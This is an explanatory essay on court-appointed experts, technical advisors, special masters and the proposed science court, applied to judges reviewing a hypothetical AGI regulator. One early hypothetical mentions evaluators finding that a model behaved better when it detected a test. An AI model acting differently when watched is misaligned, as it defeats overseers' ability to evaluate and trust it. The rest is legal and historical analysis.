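# Court-appointed experts, special masters and the science court: technical help for judges reviewing an AGI authority

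## Why generalist judges struggle to review technical agencies

Courts in the United States review the decisions of government agencies. For example, a company can ask judges to cancel a pollution limit, or a patients' group can ask them to cancel a drug approval. Nearly all of these judges are generalists who hear every kind of dispute, and few have any scientific training. American courts and scholars have come up with several ways to give them neutral technical help. A court can appoint its own expert witness, take private advice from a technical advisor, or give a defined task to a special master, who investigates and reports back. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court," in which scientists would argue disputed facts before other scientists, but Congress never adopted it.

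Court-appointed experts, special masters and the science court are all meant to address the expertise gap, the difference between what an agency's technical staff understand and what the judge reviewing them can assess. The gap would probably be widest for an AGI authority, a public body with power to license, control or run the most advanced AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No AGI authority exists, so any account of how courts would treat one has to reason from the law on existing agencies.

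An AGI authority might refuse a developer a license to train a new model because tests on smaller versions suggested that the full model could help design a pathogen. It might order a company to withdraw a model that millions of people already use, after evaluators found that the model behaved better when it detected a test. Or it might approve a model that outside scientists think unsafe, and face a lawsuit from opponents of the approval. In each case, a generalist judge would have to decide whether the authority had acted lawfully.

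### Questions of law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most challenges to federal agencies, judges decide questions of law. For forty years, the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case about factory emissions, limited that role. When a statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even if they would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 with its 6–3 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to the agency's view, and more weight when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but only as far as it persuades them.

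Congress can still leave a choice to the agency, and often does, by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" or by telling the agency to define a term. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, from nuclear law, companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard," and the statute leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase. Under such a statute, a judge decides the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Congress could write an AGI authority's statute the same way.

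*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for an advocacy group, the Center for Progressive Reform, suggests that the wording would matter a good deal. It counts results in 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. Agencies won the argument over the statute's meaning in 52 of them, or 57 percent, against 77 percent in an earlier study of cases under Chevron. They won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given the agency discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. The categories are a little circular, since a judge who finds discretion has already largely decided to uphold the agency. The count also covers only disputes over what statutes mean, not disputes over science.

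Those two kinds of dispute sometimes overlap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates "biological products," a category that includes any "protein." Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, asked whether a chain of amino acids must have a specific, defined sequence to count as a protein. A judge has to decide this because it concerns the meaning of a statute, but the answer depends on biochemistry, and Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident giving it. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that judges do not decide such questions blindly, because the parties and the outside groups that file briefs know the subject, and the court can draw on the agency's experience.

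Roberts's reply is fair when several well-informed parties argue in the open. It is weaker when the agency and the company it regulates hold nearly all the knowledge, as might well be the case with an unreleased AI model. Suppose a statute barred training any model with "dangerous autonomous capabilities." Howard Shelanski, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gave a similar example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025). He observed that relating the concentration of coal dust to cases of lung disease is statistics, while deciding what level is "dangerous" is policy. With an AI model, the parties would probably dispute the measurement as well.

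John Vecchione, a lawyer in Loper Bright's companion case, said he was highly skeptical that judges with liberal arts degrees would start correcting scientists about DNA (Reilly and King, 2024, *Post-Chevron era tests courts' readiness to tackle science*). He expected most disputes to be about agencies doing things Congress never authorized. So far, the case law on technical judgments mostly supports his view.

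### Facts and technical judgments

Judges review an agency's factual findings and technical judgments under a gentler test, arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally. Under the usual formulation, from a 1983 Supreme Court case on car safety, an agency loses if it ignored an important aspect of the problem, if its explanation runs against the evidence it had, or if it cannot connect the facts it found to the choice it made. It does not lose merely because the judge would have reached a different conclusion.

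The judge applies this test to the administrative record, the documents and data that the agency had before it when it decided. Under the record rule, she may consider nothing else, with few exceptions. Under the Chenery doctrine, she must judge the decision on the grounds on which the agency acted, so government lawyers cannot save a weak decision with a better argument they thought of later. These rules keep the judge from doing the agency's job herself. They also mean that a judge who doesn't understand the technical evidence cannot simply order a new experiment, and how free she is to bring in an expert is a separate and difficult question.

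The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, applied the test in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The case concerned ethylene oxide, a gas that manufacturers use to make antifreeze and plastics. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated that people near certain chemical plants faced a lifetime cancer risk up to four times what it generally accepts.

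EPA took eighteen years to work out how strongly the gas raises cancer risk. Using a large federal study of workers at sterilizing plants, it fitted several curves relating exposure to cancer. It compared them using two statistical measures of fit, then plotted them to see which best matched the data at low exposures, the ones that matter to people living near the plants. It chose two straight lines joined end to end, steep at low doses and flatter above. Texas's environmental agency built its own model and estimated a risk about 3,000 times lower.

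The manufacturers attacked almost every step of EPA's analysis. They argued that the workers' exposures before 1978 were largely reconstructions and that EPA had chosen a curve by eyeballing a graph. The judges rejected every challenge after checking that EPA had an answer to each one. EPA's outside reviewers had called the worker study the most appropriate data available. A later study with different exposure estimates had not documented its method well enough for anyone to evaluate it. EPA had also calculated the fit of the curves as well as looking at them. The court noted that the challengers could not name one issue they had raised during the rulemaking that EPA had failed to answer. The judges could therefore rule without asking which of two public agencies had the more accurate model, although the agencies' estimates of the cancer risk differed by a factor of 3,000.

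Foley Hoag's *Some Evidence That Deference To Agency Technical Decisions May Survive Loper-Bright* (2025) notes that the opinion came out six weeks after *Loper Bright* and never mentions it. Later rulings have mostly deferred to agencies on technical questions too. In *Seven County*, a 2025 case on environmental reviews, the Supreme Court said that courts should be most deferential to an agency's predictive or scientific judgments.

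*Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) excerpts another 2025 case, which concerned flavored e-cigarettes. The FDA had told manufacturers that it would not insist on long-term studies. A 2021 internal memorandum then treated the lack of a randomized trial or a long-running cohort study as a "fatal flaw," and the agency went on to refuse applications for more than a million products. A lower court held that the FDA had changed the rules midway. The Supreme Court read the guidance documents closely and found no improper change in the scientific evidence the agency required. An AGI authority would probably revise its testing standards just as often, and a generalist judge is reasonably well placed to police those changes, because comparing earlier guidance with a later refusal mostly requires reading.

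The D.C. Circuit applied both standards in June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA had lowered the annual limit for fine particles in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024. After a change of president, it asked the court to strike down its own rule, arguing among other things that the Clean Air Act required a "thorough review" of the science before any revision. The judges decided that legal question for themselves and disagreed with EPA. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas 2026) reports that they found enough evidence for a limit of 9. On that scientific question, they deferred to the reasoning in the 2024 record, which the agency no longer defended. The record also included advice from an independent committee of scientists, whose members had split over the old limit in 2020 and later agreed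 unanimously that it was too high. Congress had written that committee into the statute, so neutral experts had advised on the limit long before the case reached a judge.

The same court issued two more rulings that summer. In July it let EPA give steel mills more time to meet emission standards, accepting the agency's explanation that the original deadlines were technologically infeasible, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In August it upheld EPA's listing of two industrial chemicals as hazardous substances. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, explains that uncertainty about future cleanup costs did not make that decision arbitrary.

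Deference on this scale assumes that the agency's staff know more than the judge. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) urges courts to check whether the agency still employs experts on the subject and whether it consulted them. EPA announced in July 2025 that it would shed more than 3,700 employees, almost 23 percent of its staff that January, and it closed its research office.

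An AGI authority would face those questions immediately. As a new body, it would have no track record, and it would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. The president might also be able to dismiss its leaders without cause. Hickman and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from such dismissal. A judge might need technical help just to decide whether the authority had earned her deference.

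### The view from the bench

When agencies lose these cases, it is usually because they failed to answer an objection. In *Ohio v. EPA*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court considered a federal plan to cut smog-forming emissions in 23 states. Commenters had pointed out that EPA's cost analysis assumed all 23 would take part, and asked what would happen if some dropped out. Five justices found that EPA had given no reasoned response and put the plan on hold. The four dissenters concluded from the same documents that EPA's method seemed to rest on nationwide industry data, in which case the number of states made no difference. The majority declined to consider this point because the government had not argued it.

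The case is better known for an error in Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, which repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) where it meant nitrogen oxides, the compounds that help form smog. The Court soon issued a corrected version. Renée Landers, a law professor who spoke to Reilly and King, called the episode a cautionary tale about judges taking on too much. A wrong name is easy to fix, though. It is more troubling that nine justices with a full set of briefs could not agree on how the agency's calculation worked.

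Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit left the fullest description of what it is like to decide a highly technical case. Ginsburg, who sat on the same court, quotes it at length in *Appellate Courts and Independent Experts* (2010), although he thinks appeals judges should manage without outside experts. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), Wald had to review EPA's emission limits for coal-burning power plants, including whether plants could feasibly remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The record ran to several thousand pages, and there were also twelve volumes of appendices, 800 pages of briefs and EPA's 45-page statement of its reasons, single-spaced in three columns.

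Neither Wald nor her law clerk knew anything about coal mining or pollution equipment. They spent what she called "endless hours" deciphering designs for filters and precipitators, and agonized over statistical projections. They also found several errors in the agency's arithmetic. When they asked for a "brief memorandum" on how much the scrubbers' performance varied at a particular plant, they received about 150 pages.

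The arithmetic errors Wald caught show that a careful lay reader can do part of the job, such as checking sums and noticing when an objection has gone unanswered. It is harder to judge whether a scrubber's performance varies too much for a plant to meet the limit reliably, and when Wald asked for help with that question, she received more documents. The record behind an order to withdraw an AI model could be far larger than the one she reviewed and consist mostly of test transcripts and computer code.

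Wald had only her clerk and the parties' papers, though she could ask for more papers. Under each device in the table, the technical question would go to someone with scientific or technical training and, at least in principle, no stake in the result.

| Device | Who appoints | Can the parties question the expert? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 expert | A federal court, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 | Yes, by deposition and cross-examination | Testimony that becomes part of the evidence |
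| Technical advisor | The judge, under the court's inherent power | Normally no | Explanation to the judge in private; no evidence |
| Special master | The court, usually under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 | Usually only by objecting to the report | A report to the judge on a defined task |
| Science court (never adopted) | A separate public body would choose scientist-judges | Scientists on opposing sides would question each other | A judgment on the disputed scientific facts |

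## Expert witnesses appointed by the court under Rule 706

In an American lawsuit, each side normally hires and pays its own expert witnesses. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a trial judge appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. Unlike a technical advisor, a Rule 706 expert is a witness, just like the ones the parties hire.

### How the rule works

*Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging, 1986) sets out the text of Rule 706 and the procedure it creates. The rulemakers reworded the rule in 2011 without changing its substance. A longer study with the same title (Cecil and Willging, 1993) draws on interviews with 68 federal trial judges who had used the rule. Both studies come from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, and together they allow a comparison of the rule with actual practice.

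The process begins with an order to show cause, in which the judge asks the parties to explain why she should not appoint an expert. Either side may request the order, or the judge may issue it on her own initiative. The usual reason is an extreme gap between the parties' experts, although she may decline to appoint one if she thinks it would only add another opinion. An appeals court will overturn her choice only if she abused her discretion. Of 61 judges who answered a question about who first suggested an appointment, 54 had raised the idea themselves, perhaps because lawyers seldom want a witness they cannot control.

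The judge may then ask the parties for nominations. She may appoint someone both sides accept or someone neither side has named. The judges whom Cecil and Willging interviewed picked the expert without any suggestion from the parties in 41 of 66 appointments, and in 29 of those 41 they relied on people they already knew. Some took recommendations from friends, a few asked friends to serve, and one consulted his wife, who worked in the field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had done harm, but they doubted that a judge's acquaintances were a dependable source of neutral experts.

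Whoever makes the choice, the expert has to consent, since the court cannot draft her.

Next the judge tells the expert what to do, either in writing, with a copy on file for the parties, or at a conference the parties can attend. Either way, the parties learn the question as well as the answer. The instructions vary widely. One judge told a computing expert to interpret the technical language for him and not to decide the case. Another asked an expert whether a device infringed a patent, which was the whole dispute.

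The rule doesn't address whether the judge and the expert may talk alone after that. Judicial ethics generally discourage ex parte communication, which is contact with a judge without the parties present. More than half of the judges who answered had spoken with experts this way, usually with the parties' consent, and about half of those judges discussed only procedural matters such as the expert's availability. One judge recorded his discussions and disclosed their exact content to both sides. Another had the expert sit beside him through a long trial and discussed the evidence with him at every break. The parties had agreed to this, but they never learned what the two men said. An expert in that position is working as a technical advisor, even if the appointment order gives him a different title.

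A Rule 706 expert must report her findings to the parties, and usually does so in writing. Any party may then question her under oath before the trial, in a deposition, though this happened in only about one case in four. The judge or any party may call her to testify, and every party may cross-examine her, including the one that called her. The parties may also call their own experts.

The judge sets a reasonable fee for the expert. Public money covers it in criminal cases and in cases where the government takes someone's land. In other civil cases the parties pay in shares the judge sets, and the loser usually reimburses the winner. A company may therefore pay for the testimony that defeats it, which one judge called "a bitter pill." Some parties refused, and the judge had to hold a hearing to make them pay. When one side is too poor to contribute, the judge may charge the whole fee to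 the other, but most judges were very reluctant to do so.

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether to tell the jurors that the court appointed the expert. Trial lawyers' groups have argued against telling them, because they fear that jurors will treat the court's witness as infallible. Others think jurors should know that neither side picked the expert. The jury found out in six of the seven jury trials for which Cecil and Willging obtained details. In one of those six, the side helped by the expert's testimony called her to the stand "with great flourish" and had the order of appointment read aloud.

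### How often judges use it

Cecil and Willging first sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges around January 1988. Of the 431 who replied, 86, or 20 percent, had ever appointed a Rule 706 expert, and 45 of those had done so only once. The form asked for a range rather than an exact number of appointments, so the researchers used the midpoint of each range to estimate a total of about 225. A database search of published opinions at the time found only 47 cases in which a judge had made an appointment or discussed one at length.

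Doctors were the most common choice, in 24 of the cases the judges described. Engineers followed with 15, mostly in disputes over patents and trade secrets, and accountants with 12. The rest included a botanist, a geologist and a theologian who testified on whether "secular humanism" had a basis in religion.

Cases like the geologist's illustrate what Rule 706 can do. A school district or a similar body planned a school for children with multiple disabilities, and opponents said the site lay on a seismic fault.

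Distinguished experts on both sides contradicted each other bitterly. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their claim, but the defendants had denied them access to testing that might have proved it. He was also unwilling to settle a question of children's safety on a technicality. After the trial, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and he let construction go ahead.

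A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally can't appoint an expert under Rule 706, because of the record rule. The rule became an issue when a California judge appointed experts in a dispute with federal agencies over the delta smelt, a small fish.

Of the 385 judges who gave an opinion, 87 percent thought a court-appointed expert could help in at least some types of case. The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, allowing each to give more than one reason.

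| Reason for not appointing an expert | Judges who gave it (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Few cases call for such an unusual step | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

The most common answer is a little puzzling, because technical evidence came up often. Of 38 judges who had appointed one expert, 29 said that their most recent trial had involved scientific or technical evidence. Evidently, they rarely saw a case in which they were prepared to say that the lawyers had failed to explain the evidence. Many had been trial lawyers and trusted the two sides to expose the weaknesses in each other's experts. One said that if a lawyer fails to explain his case, that is his problem. This attitude makes sense in a contract dispute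 but is harder to defend when the decision affects people outside the courtroom. Several of the judges who did appoint experts mentioned public safety or the presence of children as a reason.

The practical obstacles may be larger than the table suggests. Only six of 66 judges who had made an appointment reported trouble finding a neutral expert, but that group excludes judges who looked for one and gave up. One judge who gave up had found that every expert in the field had ties to government or industry, the two parties to the case. A judge reviewing an AGI authority could easily run into the same problem.

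Timing was another difficulty, because a judge often learns how much the experts disagree only when she reads their reports or hears them testify. She can pause the case if she is deciding it herself, as the judge in the school case did, but she has little choice except to continue when a jury is waiting. Of 21 appointments made just before or during a trial, only one was in a jury case.

These figures are almost forty years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The newest of the three reports on the Federal Judicial Center's page about court-appointed experts dates from 2001. The survey also predates *Daubert*, the 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony rests on valid methods before letting a jury hear it. That duty gave judges a new reason to want scientific help, and within three years two of them had sought it on an unusual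 scale.

### The breast implant panels

In the early 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many claimed the silicone had caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. In 1992 a panel of judges sent the federal cases to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was to prepare them for trial and then return them to their home courts. By October 1999 he had received more than 27,000 cases. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) followed his use of Rule 706 for two years and compared it with a smaller effort in Oregon.

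When one of the manufacturers proposed a national panel of experts in 1994, Pointer declined because he expected it to be expensive and thought new research would soon overtake its findings. By the spring of 1996, however, judges in New York and Oregon were each looking for their own experts. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers feared that the manufacturers would outspend them in one local proceeding after another, so they asked Pointer for a single panel. The manufacturers now objected, and Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they were imitating Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs not to be thrown into the briar patch where he wants to be. He granted the plaintiffs' request that May, and the New York judges dropped their own plans.

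Six recruiters, including a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with a law degree, telephoned hundreds of scientists over six months. They wanted active researchers who understood the relevant fields but had never studied implants or taken a public position on them, which ruled out many of the people who knew the subject best. They spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. Many toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers, and some candidates mentioned such ties only when asked to sign a form. One man said on the telephone that he had no conflicts, then admitted he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee.

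The recruiters chose an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. Pointer appointed all four in August and September 1996, after each had turned the job down at least once.

Pointer asked the experts how far existing research provided "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases or disorders of the immune system. They were to review published work, not to run experiments or examine patients. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with their answers. This is a useful question for a neutral expert, and it is close to what a judge needs to know about an agency's science under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

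The recruiters had told the scientists to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the work took more than two and a half years. The parties sent over 2,000 documents, which filled 35 feet of shelf, before Judge Pointer made them list the most important ones. He had planned to give the panel an administrative chair, but the parties objected, so nobody was in charge of dividing the work or assembling the report. Because the manufacturers also objected to his speaking with the panel directly, he appointed a private lawyer to represent the scientists and carry messages between him and them. The lawyer wanted the scientists to talk to one another only with someone from his office on the line. They found this unworkable and soon called and emailed each other directly.

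The panel reported in November 1998, with a chapter by each member. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue diseases, individually or together. The toxicologist found that most of the animal data indicated that silicone implants did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe. The immunologist thought many of the human studies were badly designed, but concluded from the available evidence that implants did not produce a general abnormality in the immune system. The rheumatologist noted that many of the women's complaints were common in the general population, and could not identify a pattern distinctive to implants.

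The scientists assumed their main job was over. Pointer's order had said the final product would be videotaped testimony that courts across the country could play at trial, but several of the scientists had not understood this. In February 1999 the lawyers questioned them for up to three hours a side, and in April for eight more days on camera. The plaintiffs' lawyers also asked for the scientists' notes and drafts. The manufacturers replied that these were confidential, like an arbitrator's deliberations. Pointer disagreed because the panel members were witnesses and had no such privilege, although he protected some notes that he thought would be of no use to anyone. One scientist complained that the adversarial proceeding had not served science.

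The questioning revealed that one panel member had asked manufacturers for money to support a professional conference unrelated to implants, which the recruiters' checks had missed. He had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another, and had later accepted $750 from that second company for attending a half-day meeting. California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS* identified him as the rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell, and the company that paid the $750 as Bristol-Myers Squibb. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove him and throw out the report.

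Pointer refused. He found that Tugwell's work had been impartial and that Pointer's own instructions had been unclear, since he had deliberately left the panel free to deal with manufacturers on other subjects. He thought a complete ban would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the plaintiffs' lawyers question Tugwell about the payments at length, because Rule 706 gave them that right. He later wrote of a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who judge a study by its contents, and lawyers, who want to know who paid for it.

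The panel cost about $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000 and the parties paid the rest. The parties paid another $1.16 million for the panel's lawyers, more than the scientists cost. Editing the videotapes had cost a further $165,000 by December 2000 and was still unfinished in March 2001.

By then few trials were left at which to show them. Most of the panel's influence came from its written report, which Pointer had regarded as an intermediate step. He told Hooper and colleagues that the report had considerably affected settlement negotiations, and claims that implants had caused disease throughout the body lost much of their value. Several courts cited the report when they excluded testimony linking implants to such diseases. In one case a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which found for the plaintiff, but the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of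 reliable scientific evidence. An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the research separately in 1999 and reached conclusions consistent with the panel's.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon got his answers much faster. He had about 70 cases, and the manufacturers had filed 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific witnesses. He asked a well-known biochemist at the state's medical school, who was also his first cousin, to help find neutral scientists. None of the lawyers objected to him, though several complained that they had little say over the choice of the four scientists. Jones appointed the four as technical advisors rather than under Rule 706 so that they would not have to give depositions or testify at trial. When a plaintiff protested, he restored some of the rule's protections, including written instructions and a short hearing where the lawyers could question the advisors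 about the scientific basis of their reports.

Three of the four advisors found little support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist was more favorable and thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods. Jones still excluded their testimony. He held that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a risk high enough to establish causation under Oregon law. Sanders and Kaye (1997) wrote in *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* that the court "made legal history" with the December 1996 ruling. Jones suspended its effect until Pointer's panel had reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

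The Oregon process took about four months and cost $76,000. This was much less than the national panel cost in total, but it came to more than $1,000 per case, compared with about $80 for each of Pointer's 27,000 cases. A national panel makes sense when the same scientific question will come up thousands of times. The more important difference is in how the lawyers could question the experts. Plaintiffs' lawyers and several defense lawyers thought the Oregon hearing was inadequate, and one of the advisors agreed that the lawyers should have been able to depose him. Jones limited their questions to the science, so they could not have asked about a payment like the one to Tugwell.

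### Finding neutral experts

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), decided while Pointer's panel was still at work, Justice Stephen Breyer urged judges to seek more help of this kind. An electrician had blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals in electrical transformers. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should defer to a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude scientific testimony. It added that a judge may exclude an expert whose conclusions go too far beyond the data, even if the methods are respectable.

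Breyer agreed, but wrote separately about the burden this placed on judges, who are not scientists. He warned that wrongly admitting bad science or excluding good science could help drive a useful product off the market or leave a dangerous one on sale. He listed several ways to get help, including special masters, specially trained law clerks, and hearings at which the judge questions the experts. He also pointed to a brief from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that encouraged judges to appoint experts and suggested that established scientific bodies could recommend them.

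Two organizations tried to supply courts with experts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) set up a project to find scientists and engineers for federal judges who asked for them. Duke University's Private Adjudication Center built a registry of independent advisors, beginning with medical experts, for courts, agencies and arbitrators. Hooper and colleagues described both programs around the time they started and expected the AAAS to begin taking requests in early 2001. Neither program seems to have published how many appointments resulted, so it is hard to say how much judges used them.

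Even a very good registry would have had a limited effect. Judges would not have had to telephone friends to find an expert, and the registry's staff could have checked for conflicts before a case arose. But only 14 of the 81 judges in the earlier study mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert. Far more said they rarely saw a case that called for one, or preferred to leave the evidence to the lawyers.

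### Whether the expert decides the case

One judge told Cecil and Willging, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case," and the outcomes they collected give this view some support. They asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes and two said no. In the other five cases, the expert had explained the evidence without giving advice, or the judge had combined the expert's information with other sources.

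Juries also tended to follow the court's expert. In one group of cases, workers claimed that workplace conditions had injured them, and a court-appointed doctor examined each worker. The juries followed the doctor's opinion every time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes against. In a series of asbestos trials, juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases about whether disease was present.

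Cecil and Willging were rightly cautious about these numbers, because they had asked only whether the result matched the expert's view, not whether the expert had caused it. Of the 51 judges who said yes, 21 added that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the main one. Judges also tend to appoint an expert when the evidence is evenly balanced or one side has offered none, and any credible new witness is then likely to tip the result. There would be little point in appointing an expert who made no difference. In a controlled experiment that Cecil and Willging cite, mock jurors gave no more weight to a court-appointed expert than to one hired by a party.

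Cross-examination does not seem to have tested court-appointed experts much in ordinary cases, although the standard reply to the judge's complaint is that it will expose an expert's mistakes. Of 20 judges who described an expert's testimony in court, 15 said that at least one side had cross-examined the expert. None suggested that the questioning had ruffled the expert, and Cecil and Willging saw no sign that it had been rigorous. Lawyers may have decided that attacking a witness the judge had chosen would not help them.

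The breast implant panel faced much tougher questioning, from well-funded lawyers with their own scientific advisers. The lawyers found Tugwell's payments, and they criticized the panel for leaving out a polymer chemist and a pathologist and for ignoring studies they considered significant. Yet Hooper and colleagues record no scientific error, exposed by the questioning, that would have changed the conclusions. There may have been no such error to find, since the Institute of Medicine's committee agreed with the panel. The episode is therefore good evidence that cross-examination can uncover a conflict of interest, but it reveals little about whether cross-examination can uncover a scientific mistake. The judge or jury would also have to recognize the mistake when a lawyer pointed it out, and how well non-experts can do that is a separate problem.

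Another protection is for judges to decide the legal question themselves. In both cases where the outcome departed from the expert's view, the judge decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical issue. Jones did something similar in Oregon when he measured the epidemiological studies against the level of risk that state law required. In a 1987 patent case, the court's expert testified that two machines were "functionally equivalent" because they performed some of the same operations. The patent owner argued that this settled the matter, since equivalence is also a legal test for infringement. The appeals court answered that the man was a technical expert, not a legal one, and held there was no infringement.

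Pointer told his panel to apply the usual standards of proof in their own fields. A plaintiffs' lawyer objected that scientists ask for much greater certainty than a civil court, where a plaintiff has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. A panel that finds no reliable scientific basis for a link has not quite answered the question a jury would face. The evidence in this case was so weak that the difference probably didn't matter, but in a closer case it could decide the outcome. Cross-examining the expert about her studies would not fix the problem, because the problem would be in the judge's instructions.

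## Technical advisors who work privately with the judge

Judge Jones in Oregon spared his four scientists from depositions by appointing them as technical advisors. No federal rule provides for such an appointment. It rests on a court's inherent authority, the powers a court has because it could not do its work without them.

### Where the power comes from

The leading case is *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), which concerned an auditor. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that courts may provide themselves with "appropriate instruments required for the performance of their duties," including people from outside the court.

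Judge Pettine's trial court opinion in *Reilly v. United States* (1988) traces the practice to fourteenth-century Valencia, where maritime judges consulted sailors and merchants about the customs of the sea. In 1648 English judges had to decide whether capture by pirates was one of the "perils of the sea" that excused a carrier from delivering his cargo. They asked the master of Trinity House, a society of ship captains, and some merchants, who said that it was, and the carrier won.

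An advisor adds no evidence and makes no findings, so she does not have to report to the parties as a Rule 706 expert does, and they may never learn what she told the judge. In a jury trial, the jurors need not know that she exists (Finnerty, Nickerson and Weida, *Behind the Curtain*, 2016).

It is difficult to limit an advisor to explanation. Pettine, drawing on a 1958 study for the Senate, thought the advisor could translate technical language, set out what the two sides disagree about, and relate the dispute to the general principles of the science. Those tasks are all teaching, but he thought she could also give her own opinion on the disputed technical facts and even run experiments, which is much closer to what a witness does. The appeals court that reviewed his decision described a narrower role, that of a "sounding board" who would help the judge learn the jargon and theory in the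 testimony and think through the technical problems.

### Carl Kaysen and the shoe machinery case

In 1947 the federal government brought an antitrust suit against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, which had about 75 percent of the market for shoemaking equipment. After two years of pretrial proceedings, Judge Charles Wyzanski of Massachusetts decided he needed an economist. In December 1950 he hired Carl Kaysen, an assistant professor at Harvard, as his law clerk. *Kaysen Marks 1st Year as Law Aid* (1951), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, called the appointment unprecedented in American history. Kaysen told the paper that his duties to the judge came after his duties to the university.

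Kaysen read the transcripts and exhibits and discussed the trial with Wyzanski two or three times a week. At the end he wrote a memorandum that analyzed the facts and suggested remedies. According to Pettine, Wyzanski used it much as he used the parties' briefs, except that he did not let the parties see it. Kaysen then resigned, but Wyzanski still sent him a draft of the findings and the decree for comment. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1954. Two years later Kaysen published a book about the case, which made his economic analysis public, but too late for anyone to answer it in court.

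United Shoe had objected to the arrangement during the trial. Wyzanski replied that he did not have to notify the lawyers when he read a book on economics. Ginsburg calls this a powerful point, but he points out that a book's author doesn't know the facts of the case and so cannot tell the judge how to decide it. Kaysen knew the facts very well, and his memorandum even addressed the remedy.

Wyzanski later changed his mind and concluded that it would have been better to have an independent expert who conferred with each side in the other's presence, gave both sides his report and faced cross-examination. Rule 706 has provided for something close to this since 1975.

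### The safeguards

Appeals courts began to set limits with the Reilly case. Heather Reilly suffered severe brain damage at birth in a Navy hospital in 1984, after a doctor failed to perform a caesarean in time. The government admitted liability, so Pettine only had to decide damages, which meant estimating the girl's lost earnings and the cost of her care over 70 years.

After the main part of the trial, Pettine started calling economists without telling the lawyers. The first, at Brown University, had already discussed the case with the family's lawyer. Another did not want to get involved in litigation. Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island accepted. The government found out by accident, when one of its lawyers called the economist at Brown. At a conference in April 1987, Pettine told both sides that he intended to hire an advisor. The government did not object or ask who it would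 be. In July he awarded the family about $11 million, and the government then asked for a new trial.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the appointment in *Reilly v. United States*. Judge Selya (1988), writing for the court, warned that suitable cases would be "hen's-teeth rare" and called an advisor a near-to-last resort. An advisor may not brief the judge on the law or look for facts outside the record. Selya advised judges in future cases to name the candidate in advance, so that the parties can object to bias or inexperience, and to put the advisor's duties in writing or explain them to the advisor on the record in front of the lawyers. Afterward, the advisor should swear in an affidavit that he kept to those duties.

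Selya added that his court would reverse a judgment if the safeguards were wholly inadequate. Pettine had followed little of this advice, but the government still lost because it had not objected until it saw the advisor's bill.

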